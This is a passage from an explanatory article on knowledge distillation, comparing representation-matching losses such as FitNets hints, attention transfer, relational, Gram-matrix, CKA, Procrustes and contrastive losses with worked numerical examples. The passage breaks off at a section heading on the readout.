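# Representation-Matching Distillation: Does a Student Network Inherit What Its Teacher Does?

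## What does it mean for a student network to match a teacher's representations?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large network, or an ensemble of several, that performs well but costs too much to run for millions of users, and the student is usually smaller. In ordinary training, a network learns from labels that people have attached to the data, such as "cat" or "truck". In distillation, the student learns partly or wholly from the teacher's responses to the same inputs. The method began as a way to compress networks, and Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe its spread into computer vision, language models and scientific modelling.

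The simplest kind of distillation trains the student to copy only the teacher's outputs. Many later methods also train the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's. Researchers still have to test whether a student that processes inputs like the teacher also behaves like the teacher, even though this is natural to expect, and testing it requires defining some terms.

A network works in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers, its input, into a new list, its activations, and the last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. One can cut such a network in two at any layer. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, writes the result as

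$$f(x) = W(H(x)).$$

Here $H$ maps an input $x$ to its activations at the cut, and $W$ is the later layers, which turn those activations into an output. Han calls $W$ the reader; it is also called the readout. The function $f$ is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including untried inputs. The representation is the set of activations that $H$ produces for a chosen set of inputs, called the probe set. The probe set is part of the definition because different probe images give a different table of numbers for the same layer of the same network. Two networks can differ in the $H$ part or the $W$ part. In an animal classifier, for example, the representation might place cats close to foxes and far from trucks, while the readout sets the boundary between "cat" and "fox".

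### Matching the outputs

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which implies that the student should copy the teacher's function.

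A classifier's output includes the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers as well as its top answer. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, a network shown a BMW will hardly ever call it a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to call it a carrot. In a numerical example from Fang and colleagues, a teacher given a picture labeled only "cat" might assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit.

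The probabilities come from scores called logits, one per class, which the softmax function converts:

$$p_k^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution. If the cat probabilities above came from a temperature of 1, the same logits at a temperature of 4 would give roughly 0.37, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.15. The flattening matters on easy tasks, where the teacher is almost certain of every answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for a differently written 2 the order is reversed. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but probabilities that small barely affect the training loss until a higher temperature enlarges them.

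The student then minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_k p_{T,k}^{\tau}\,\log p_{S,k}^{\tau}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary penalty for missing the correct label, computed at a temperature of 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the output-matching loss, which is lowest when the student's softened probabilities $p_S$ equal the teacher's, $p_T$. The gradients of the soft term shrink as $1/\tau^2$, so the factor $\tau^2$ keeps changes in temperature from shifting the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on the label term. They also showed that at very high temperatures the output-matching loss amounts to a squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided that each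 set of logits averages zero.

This loss puts no direct constraint on what happens inside the student. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added one: they first trained the student's middle layer to predict the activations of the teacher's middle layer, and only then matched outputs. A penalty of this sort is a representation-matching loss. Fang and colleagues write the general recipe as

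$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \lambda_{\text{rel}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}},$$

with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ here including the label term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ compares activations, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$ compares relations among examples (which inputs lie close together and which far apart), and the two $\lambda$s set how much each counts.

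### The Gram matrix and CKA

To claim that two representations match, we need a way to compare them. Subtracting one table of activations from the other generally doesn't work, because the layers may have different numbers of neurons. Even when the numbers are equal, the fifth neuron of one network need not correspond to the fifth neuron of the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by first measuring how similar the inputs are to each other within each network, then comparing those similarities between networks.

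Let $X$ hold the teacher's activations, with one row per probe input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ hold the student's activations for the same inputs. First subtract from every column its mean, so that a constant offset in a neuron has no effect. This is centering. The Gram matrix of the teacher is then

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j,$$

and the student's is $L = YY^{\top}$. Each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations, so the matrix is a table of how alike the network makes every pair of inputs. With 1,000 probe images it measures 1,000 by 1,000 however many neurons the layer has.

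Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, each treated as one long vector, and it runs from 0 to 1.

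Suppose the probe set contains two cats and a truck, and the teacher's layer has a single neuron with centered activations 1, 1 and −2. A student with activations −2, −2 and 4 has a Gram matrix four times the teacher's, and its CKA with the teacher is 1. A student with activations 0, 3 and −3, which puts the first cat halfway between the second cat and the truck, has a CKA of 0.75.

The score doesn't change when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others, even though the next layer could undo that too. Kornblith and colleagues kept this sensitivity because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as probe inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers.

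*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a high CKA score applies only to the inputs in the sample, unless those inputs are rich enough to determine the rest. The formula also uses only $X$ and $Y$, so it does not take the readout $W$ into account.

### What "the student learned from the teacher" can mean

Saying that a student network matches its teacher's representations can mean at least four things. The student may be more accurate than it would have been without the teacher. Its representations may resemble the teacher's. It may give the same answers as the teacher on familiar data, including the same mistakes. It may also behave like the teacher on out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from the data used in training or distillation. Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as if it established another.

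Most distillation papers measure accuracy. In the best-known early result, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it made 146 test errors. When they added the soft outputs of a larger network as targets, the small network made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. But the small network had no regularization (a safeguard against overfitting) when trained alone, so some of the gain may have come from the smoothing effect of soft targets rather than from anything particular to that teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this with an empty teacher, which assigns equal probability to every class whatever the input. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained without a teacher averaged 95.2%, the best distilled students 95.4%, and students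 of the empty teacher 95.7%. On a harder image set with augmented training data, the figures were 64.0%, 64.4% and 65.7% respectively, though accuracy fell to 40% when the empty teacher got most of the weight. The *FitNets* student even outperformed its teacher on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, scoring 91.61% against 90.18%, so it was not a copy.

Similarity between representations also needs a baseline. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, develop similar representations in corresponding layers. A high CKA between student and teacher might therefore have nothing to do with the matching loss. It also doesn't establish how the student behaves. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs, and that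 similar outputs can come from different representations.

For answers on familiar data the usual measure is agreement, the share of $n$ test inputs on which teacher and student have the same top class, right or wrong:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k\, p_{T,k}(x_i) = \arg\max_k\, p_{S,k}(x_i)\right].$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call this kind of match fidelity and distinguish it from generalization, meaning accuracy on new data of the same kind. They show how raw agreement can mislead as a measure of fidelity. Suppose three independently trained networks are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, because they can both be right on at most 55% and both be wrong on at most 5%. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because both must be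 right on at least that many. The second network therefore agrees with the third more than the first does, but this doesn't make it a better distillation of the third, since neither was trained on the other.

A student can agree more with its teacher while becoming less accurate. When Stanton et al. distilled a network into a student with the same architecture and added synthetic images to the distillation data, agreement rose but test accuracy fell. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely a student's responses resemble the teacher's and how well the student performs.

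The most demanding claim is that the student behaves like its teacher on unfamiliar data. Two networks can agree on a test set because its images are easy, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences that a familiar test set hides. An early result hints that distillation can transfer some behaviour beyond the data used for it. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation data, and the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected a single bias term that had made it answer "3" too rarely. A network trained on the same images with labels alone would have had no examples from which to learn that class. Still, a missing digit is a mild departure from the training data. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They distilled on ordinary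 photographs and then counted matching answers on sketches and stylized images, with an independent student as the baseline.

An independent student has the same architecture as the distilled student but trains without the teacher. Any resemblance it has to the teacher comes from shared data, shared architecture or the fact that good classifiers are often right about the same images, so only resemblance beyond that level can count as transfer. Some researchers add stricter controls. Stanton and colleagues compare the student with a second student, distilled by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, distillation has improved the classifier without making it a closer copy of that teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues count a result as transfer only when most of their measures of output similarity improve significantly over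 both the student of the empty teacher and a network that starts from the teacher's own initial weights but trains on the data in a different order.

### Networks as stand-ins for people

These distinctions also matter outside compression, because some researchers now use people as the teacher. A human-alignment regularizer is an added loss that pulls a network's representations towards human similarity judgements or brain recordings, in the hope that the network will generalize more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a vision model to people's choices of the odd one out among three images and used it to teach other models. Those models became more accurate on several tests, some of which used data that differed from the training data. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the work as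 evidence that bringing models closer to human knowledge makes them more robust and better at generalizing. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) adds correlational evidence. It compared many vision models with human brain scans and found that the models that matched the scans more closely also tended to generalize better.

The correlation could have a common cause, such as better training data. The experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues is stronger evidence, since they changed the representations and then measured the effect. But the improvement on the shifted data was in accuracy, and a network can get more sketches or odd photographs right without making the mistakes a person would make. Generalizing as people do means behaving as they do on unfamiliar data. The training signal is much narrower than that claim about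 the network's whole function, since it consists of similarities among a limited set of images.

When the teacher is a person, it is hard to test whether a student network that matches the person's representations also works the same way. Experimenters can collect only a limited number of judgements, and recordings cover a small sample of neurons. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, call a brain target "essentially a black box". They therefore replaced brain recordings with the activations of networks whose design they knew, to test whether the usual scores would identify the right architecture. In several layers a standard regression score ranked a wrong architecture first, and in one case it favoured a network with recurrent connections when the target had none. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*,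 argues for such tests in general because researchers can observe and manipulate an artificial network perfectly.

The same substitution works for distillation. When the teacher is a network, an experimenter can match the student's representations to the teacher's on one set of images, run both networks on any other set, and count how often they agree. The experimenter can also train a second teacher for comparison, which is impossible when the teacher is a person.

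Matching a teacher network is easier than matching a human brain, because the network's activations are complete and free of noise, and teacher and student have often learned from the same data. If matching representations doesn't give the student the teacher's behaviour in this case, there is little reason to expect it to when the teacher is a brain. Success between networks would be weaker evidence about brains, since a brain differs from any student network in far more ways than two networks differ from each other.

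## How do the main representation-matching losses work?

Representation-matching losses differ mainly in what they compare. Some compare the teacher's and student's activations for one input at a time, some compare maps of where in an image a layer responds most, and others compare the distances or similarities between the activations for several inputs. This choice determines which differences between teacher and student raise the loss.

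A small example is enough to check most of these losses by hand. Suppose the teacher's layer has two neurons, and three inputs produce the activations

$$t_1=(1,0),\qquad t_2=(0,1),\qquad t_3=(-1,-1).$$

The student's layer also has two neurons. Its activations are the same three points, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled:

$$s_1=(0,2),\qquad s_2=(-2,0),\qquad s_3=(2,-2).$$

Comparing the two networks neuron by neuron gives squared errors of 5, 5 and 10, a total of 20. But the two triangles have the same shape, and the student's next layer could undo the rotation and doubling with one matrix multiplication. Plain squared error therefore penalizes a difference that need not affect later layers.

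### Predicting the teacher's activations

Romero and colleagues avoided this penalty by adding a small extra layer, the regressor, on top of the student's chosen layer. The regressor $r$ turns the student's activations $s(x)$ into a prediction of the teacher's activations $t(x)$, and the loss is half the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t(x) - r(s(x))\rVert^2 .$$

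Training adjusts the regressor's weights along with the student's. In the example, a regressor that turns $(a,b)$ into $(b/2,\,-a/2)$ maps every student point onto the corresponding teacher point, so the error falls from 20 to 0.

The regressor also matches layers of different sizes, but it can become very large if poorly designed. A layer in an image network usually holds a stack of grids called channels, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Suppose the teacher's layer has 100 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, and the student's has 50 channels on a 10-by-10 grid. A regressor that connects every student activation to every teacher activation needs 32 million weights. Romero and colleagues instead used a convolutional regressor, which slides a small filter across the grid. A 3-by-3 filter reduces the student's grid to the teacher's size and needs only 45,000 weights.

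The hint loss requires only that the regressor can compute the teacher's activations from the student's. The student can therefore stretch some directions more than others, because the regressor can undo the stretching. The student can also hold extra information that the regressor discards. Romero and colleagues drop the hint loss once output matching begins, so the matched layer is then free to change.

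Many later methods keep the activation term throughout training and apply it at several layers. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, write this version for language models as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \sum_i \text{dist}\big(A_i\, h^{S}_{\varsigma_i},\; h^{T}_{\tau_i}\big),$$

where $h^S_{\varsigma_i}$ and $h^T_{\tau_i}$ are the activations of the $i$-th pair of layers. The matrix $A_i$ is a learned projection, the simplest kind of regressor. If the two layers have the same width, $A_i$ can be the identity matrix, which leaves the student's activations as they are. In that case the loss is a direct comparison again, and the student in the example would pay the full 20.

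### Matching where a layer responds

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, compare much less. At each location in the grid they square the activations of all the channels and add them up:

$$Q_{h,w} = \sum_{c} |A_{c,h,w}|^2 .$$

The result is a single map of where the layer responds strongly. They call it an attention map, though it has nothing to do with the attention mechanism inside transformers. They write each map as a vector, scale it to length 1, and penalize the distance between the student's map and the teacher's:

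$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^{j}}{\lVert Q_S^{j}\rVert_2} - \frac{Q_T^{j}}{\lVert Q_T^{j}\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $j$ runs over the paired layers and $\beta$ sets the weight. The method adds no parameters and works with any number of channels, because the sum removes the channel dimension. The two grids do need the same height and width, or one map has to be interpolated to fit the other.

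If the three points in the example are three locations in one image, with two channels, the teacher's map is 1, 1, 2 and the student's is 4, 4, 8. Scaling makes the maps identical, so the loss is 0. But a student with activations $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ also has the map 1, 1, 2, even though its activations are the same at the first two locations and the teacher's differ. The attention loss constrains how strongly a layer responds at each location, but not what it responds to.

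Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried a version based on gradients. For each pixel, they compute how much a small change to it would alter the network's classification loss, and they train the student to match the teacher's sensitivities. This version depends on the whole network, including the readout, whereas a loss on activations depends only on the layers up to the matched one. It also takes more compute, since each training step needs a second backward pass.

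### Distances and angles

Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, propose two relational losses, one for the distances between inputs and one for the angles they form. The distance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{i\neq j} \ell\!\left(\frac{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert}{\mu_T},\; \frac{\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert}{\mu_S}\right),$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ are the average distances between inputs in the current mini-batch, the small group of inputs that a network processes in one training step. The function $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small difference but only linearly with a large one.

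In the example, the teacher's three distances are $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt5$, with an average of 1.96. Dividing by the average gives 0.72, 1.14 and 1.14. The student's distances and their average are both twice as large, so dividing gives the same three values and the loss is 0.

The angle loss takes three inputs at a time and compares the cosine of the angle at one of them between teacher and student. The angles of the teacher's triangle have cosines of 0.80, 0.32 and 0.32. Rotating a triangle and doubling its size doesn't change its angles, so this loss is also 0.

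Neither loss adds any parameters, and the two layers can have different widths because a distance is a single number in a space of any dimension. Neither loss constrains the position, orientation or overall size of the student's arrangement. This matters most at the output layer. A student that swapped its probabilities for "cat" and "truck" on every image would keep every distance and angle but label cats as trucks. Park and colleagues therefore advise against using the losses alone where individual output values matter. For image retrieval, where a system only has to find an image's nearest neighbours, they trained students on the relational losses without labels.

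### Matching Gram matrices

Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, compare Gram matrices instead of distances. For a mini-batch of $b$ images they compute each network's $b$-by-$b$ Gram matrix and scale each row to length 1. The loss is the average squared difference between the two tables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\lVert G_T - G_S\rVert_F^2 ,$$

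with one such term for each pair of layers. In the example, the Gram matrices before scaling are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&-4\\0&4&-4\\-4&-4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry of $L$ is four times the matching entry of $K$. Scaling the rows removes the factor of four, so the loss is 0.

The CKA score can also serve as a loss. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, minimize

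$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKA}} = 1-\text{CKA}(X,Y),$$

which is 0 in the example because $L$ is a multiple of $K$ and both sets of points already have a mean of zero. According to Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also used CKA to distill image models, and Dasgupta and Cohn (2025) used it for language models in place of a learned projection.

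A uniform change in the scale of the student's features doesn't affect the earlier relational losses, although Saha and colleagues motivate their own loss by arguing that the earlier ones force the student to copy the teacher's scale. Park and colleagues divide by the average distance, and Tung and Mori scale each row, so both losses are 0 when the student's features are exactly double the teacher's. A better argument for CKA is that it centers the features. Tung and Mori don't subtract the mean, so a constant shift in the student's activations can raise their loss.

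Two more students show where the losses differ. The first multiplies the first coordinate of each of the teacher's points by 10, giving $(10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The second adds $(2,2)$ to each of the teacher's points, giving $(3,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(1,1)$.

| Loss | Rotated and doubled | One axis stretched tenfold | Every point shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 20 | 162 | 24 |
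| Squared error after a learned projection | 0 | 0 | 0, if the projection can add a constant |
| Distance loss (Park and colleagues) | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Similarity-preserving loss (Tung and Mori) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| CKA loss (Saha and colleagues) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each loss has its own scale. The learned projection is the most permissive. The shift raises the similarity-preserving loss far more than the stretching does, even though a bias term in the next layer could cancel the shift.

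Bhattarai and colleagues propose two stricter losses, both for activations that have first been scaled to length 1. The simpler one is the unscaled difference between the Gram matrices, $\lVert K-L\rVert_F$, which is 0 only if every inner product agrees. The other is the Procrustes distance. When the two layers have the same width, it is the error that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of the student's points. A formula that also covers different widths is

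$$\mathcal{D}_{P}^2 = \text{tr}(K)+\text{tr}(L)-2\,\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_* ,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the teacher's and student's activations, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ adds up its singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the two sets of activations vary together along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

For the example's raw points, the squared Procrustes distance is $4+16-16=4$. The best rotation lines up the triangles, so the remaining 4 comes entirely from the doubling. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 before computing the losses brings both to 0.

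The formulas also suggest why Procrustes and CKA can favour different students. Procrustes adds up the singular values, while CKA's numerator adds up the squares of those same values. If two directions have singular values of 10 and 1, the weaker one supplies 9% of the plain sum but only 1% of the sum of squares, so a student trained on CKA gains little by matching it. Bhattarai and colleagues prove that CKA can come close to 1 while many inner products still disagree.

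A loss that requires the student's Gram matrix to equal the teacher's cannot reach 0 if the student is too narrow. Equal Gram matrices must have the same rank, meaning that the activations span the same number of independent directions. A student layer with 500 neurons therefore cannot match teacher activations that span 1,000 dimensions. Bhattarai and colleagues assume for their analysis that the teacher's features lie almost entirely in a subspace small enough for the student.

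### Telling matching pairs from mismatched ones

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, turn matching into a guessing game. A small model called the critic receives one teacher representation and one student representation, and estimates the probability that both came from the same input. Training adjusts the student and the critic together to make those estimates as accurate as possible. They maximize

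$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\big[\log h(T,S)\big] + N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\big[\log(1-h(T,S))\big],$$

where each matching pair comes with $N$ mismatched pairs, the negatives. The critic has the form

$$h(T,S)=\frac{e^{\,g^T(T)\cdot g^S(S)/\tau}}{e^{\,g^T(T)\cdot g^S(S)/\tau}+N/M}.$$

$M$ is the number of inputs in the data set and $\tau$ is a temperature. The functions $g^T$ and $g^S$ linearly project both representations to the same width, then scale them to length 1. The projection weights are the only extra parameters. The representations come from the penultimate layer, just before the logits.

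Tian and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one network's representation of an input tells you about the other's. They prove that

$$I(T;S)\;\geq\;\log N+\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}},$$

so training the student raises a lower bound on the mutual information, and more negatives make the bound tighter. Mutual information alone asks for very little, though. On a finite set of training images it is already at its maximum once each network gives every image a representation of its own, however the student arranges them. Most of the constraint must therefore come from the critic's form, which requires matching representations to line up after a linear projection and mismatched ones to point in other directions.

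The three-point example shows how the contrastive loss differs from copying the teacher's geometry. Suppose the projections line up each student point exactly with its teacher point. Inputs 1 and 2 then lie at right angles, with an inner product of 0. With three inputs and two negatives for each, the critic's formula gives a probability of $1/(1+\tfrac{2}{3})=0.6$ that teacher point 1 and student point 2 come from the same input, although they don't. The projections can fix this by spreading the three directions to 120 degrees apart in both networks. At a temperature of 0.07, the probability drops to about 0.1%, although neither network's own activations have changed. A good contrastive score therefore shows that the inputs are easy to pair up across the two networks, but not that cats lie as close to foxes in the student as in the teacher.

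### Which layers to pair

Most of these losses can apply to any layer, so a designer has to choose which student layer imitates which teacher layer. Romero and colleagues chose the middle of each network and warned that matching at a later layer gives the student less flexibility and risks constraining it too much. They used "middle" loosely in one experiment, where the student's 11th layer imitated the teacher's 2nd because the student was much deeper.

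Zagoruyko and Komodakis pair layers by the structure of the network. Their image networks consist of groups of blocks, each working at one grid size. They can put a loss after every block if teacher and student have the same depth, and after each group if the depths differ. Relational and contrastive losses usually compare layers near the end of the network. Park et al. and Saha et al. use the last pooling layer, and Tung and Mori use the last convolutional layer. Tung and Mori suggest that similarities in early layers are less informative because those layers respond to patterns found in most images.

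Researchers have proposed many more elaborate rules for pairing layers in transformers, including evenly spaced layers, learned mixtures of all the teacher's layers, and a new random selection after each pass through the data. To test whether such choices matter, Yu and colleagues distilled 12-layer language models into three-layer students with four pairings. The forward pairing matched early layers with early layers and late with late. The reverse pairing reversed that order, a third shuffled it, and the last matched every student layer to the teacher's middle layer.

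The pairing made surprisingly little difference. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the four pairings scored within one percentage point of each other when the student started from copied teacher weights, and within about five points when it started from random weights. Even the reverse pairing worked better than training without matching on most tasks.

Yu and colleagues explain this by the angle between two arrows, one drawn from the student's current activations to an early teacher layer and the other to a late one. They found that this angle is usually acute, so either target pulls the student in roughly the same direction. The explanation is plausible, but the acute angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can arise even if the two teacher layers have nothing in common. For example, if the student's activations and those of the two teacher layers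 are vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, their tips form an equilateral triangle and the angle between the arrows is 60 degrees. An acute angle helps explain why early training steps would be similar, but less so why the finished students would be.

Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, describe a case where layer choice does matter. They trained the student's layers up to the last matched one on activation losses alone. They trained the later layers on labels and blocked the label gradient from reaching the earlier layers. The standard choice of teacher layers often failed under this scheme.

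To choose better ones, Cooper and colleagues score each teacher layer with

$$Q = \mathcal{S}+\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,\mathcal{E}} .$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the average cosine similarity within a class minus the average between classes, so it is high when the layer separates the classes. $\mathcal{I}$ is high when images of the same class still differ in many directions. The labels don't carry this information. $\mathcal{E}$ compares the length of the activation vectors with the smallest length that would keep the classes equally far apart. It penalizes very long vectors because they tended to make training unstable. The student then imitates the four highest-scoring layers. Cooper and colleagues chose this formula after it gave the best results in preliminary tests, so its success is partly due to that selection.

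The two findings can both be right. Every student network that Yu and colleagues trained also learned from the teacher's outputs, and that signal reached all its layers, so it could make up for a strange layer pairing. Cooper and colleagues removed that signal from most of the network, so the early layers learned only from the activation loss. The experiments also differ in that one used language models and the other used image classifiers.

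A rule for choosing layers in convolutional networks may pick poor layers in vision transformers. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and usually keep one vector per patch through all the layers, so they lack the changes in grid size that mark the stages of a convolutional network. For their baseline methods, Cooper and colleagues chose transformer layers at the relative depths that are standard in convolutional networks. But their own score peaked before the end of a 34-layer convolutional teacher and then fell, while in the vision transformer teacher it did not fall in the final layers.

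### Bridging different widths

The more flexible a projection is, the less the student's own layer has to resemble the teacher's for the loss to be small. Cooper and colleagues cut an earlier multi-layer projector down to one layer, consisting of pooling to align the grids and a convolution without a bias term. For transformers, they use a one-dimensional version that runs along the sequence of patches. Bhattarai and colleagues raise the same concern about linear projections, and note that restricting the matrix to what are in effect rotations brings the loss close to the Procrustes distance.

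The choice of which networks to project also matters. Romero and colleagues project only the student, so the target is the teacher's full activations. Tian and colleagues project both networks into a shared space, so training can also change which aspects of the teacher's representation affect the loss. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) describes a related contrastive method that trains both projections and discards them afterwards, so they add no computation when the student is in use. Because the projections are discarded, the finished student also lacks the map that aligned its activations with the teacher's.

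Losses that compare distances or Gram matrices don't need projections. Fang and colleagues think these relational losses are often more robust when the teacher and student have very different architectures.

### What fits in a mini-batch

A relational loss can compare only inputs in the same mini-batch. A batch of 128 images has 8,128 pairs and about a million angles, and Park and colleagues use all of them. But a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs. With random batches, any two images share a batch about once in 394 passes through the data. Over 200 passes, the training length that both Park and colleagues and Tung and Mori used on small images, about 60% of all pairs never share a batch. The student has to learn those relations indirectly, through other images that shared a batch with each of the two.

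The target similarity between two images can also change depending on which other images are in the batch. Park and colleagues divide distances by the batch average, Tung and Mori scale each row by its similarities to the other images in the batch, and CKA subtracts the batch mean. Random batches may also contain few similar pairs. For retrieval tasks, Park and colleagues guarantee some by putting five images of each sampled category into a batch.

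Contrastive distillation avoids the limit with a memory bank, which stores representations from earlier batches. *Representational Difference Distillation* (Mugisha and Irakiza, 2026) uses the usual settings of 128-dimensional projections and 16,384 negatives per image. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* estimates that such a bank takes about 655 megabytes per network for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. Its method draws negatives from the current batch instead, which takes 0.13 megabytes and avoids outdated entries but gives each image far fewer comparisons.

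Mugisha and Irakiza also change which comparisons the student makes. Every 20 passes, they rank each image's neighbours across the whole training set, in both the teacher and the student. The loss then moves the student's representation of an image towards the neighbour that the teacher ranks much closer than the student does, and away from images that the student wrongly places nearby. Images get more weight when the two rankings disagree more. The target is always a neighbour, whereas Tian and colleagues' method moves the student's representation of an image towards the teacher's representation of the same image. Mugisha and Irakiza's loss therefore corrects how the images are arranged without directly matching the two networks' representations of any one image.

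### Weighting the terms

The weights in published work range from less than 1 to several thousand, mostly because the losses have different scales. Tung and Mori use a weight of 3,000. Each row of their tables has length 1, so the squared difference between two rows is at most 4, and dividing by $b^2$ caps the loss at $4/b$. For a batch of 128, that cap is about 0.03, and a weight of 3,000 raises it to about 94. Zagoruyko and Komodakis explicitly make a similar correction, dividing 1,000 by the number of locations in the map and by the batch size, which gives a weight of 0.12 for an 8-by-8 map and a batch of 128. CKA always lies between 0 and 1, and Saha and colleagues use a weight of 1.

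For classification, Park and colleagues weight the distance loss at 25 and the angle loss at 50, and add both to the ordinary label loss. Mugisha and Irakiza weight the contrastive loss at 0.8 and the label loss at 1, with no output matching, as in the standard implementation of Tian and colleagues' method.

The balance can also change during training. Zagoruyko and Komodakis gradually reduce the weight of the attention loss when they combine it with output matching, so that it interferes less with learning the harder examples. The two kinds of loss can push the student's weights in conflicting directions. Cooper and colleagues describe earlier work that switched off the activation loss when this happened, but they instead removed the output and label losses from the matched layers.

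If a student trained to match both the teacher's activations and its outputs gives the teacher's answers, either signal could be responsible. Separating their effects requires at least two students, one trained with the output-matching weight set to zero and the other with the representation-matching weight set to zero.

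## Why can a student match the teacher's representations and still compute something else?

A student can give wrong answers even when its representation-matching loss is zero or very close to it. Its readout may not fit its representation. The representation may lack a direction that barely affects the similarity score but determines the answer. Or the student's representations may match the teacher's on the probe set but not on other inputs.

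### The readout

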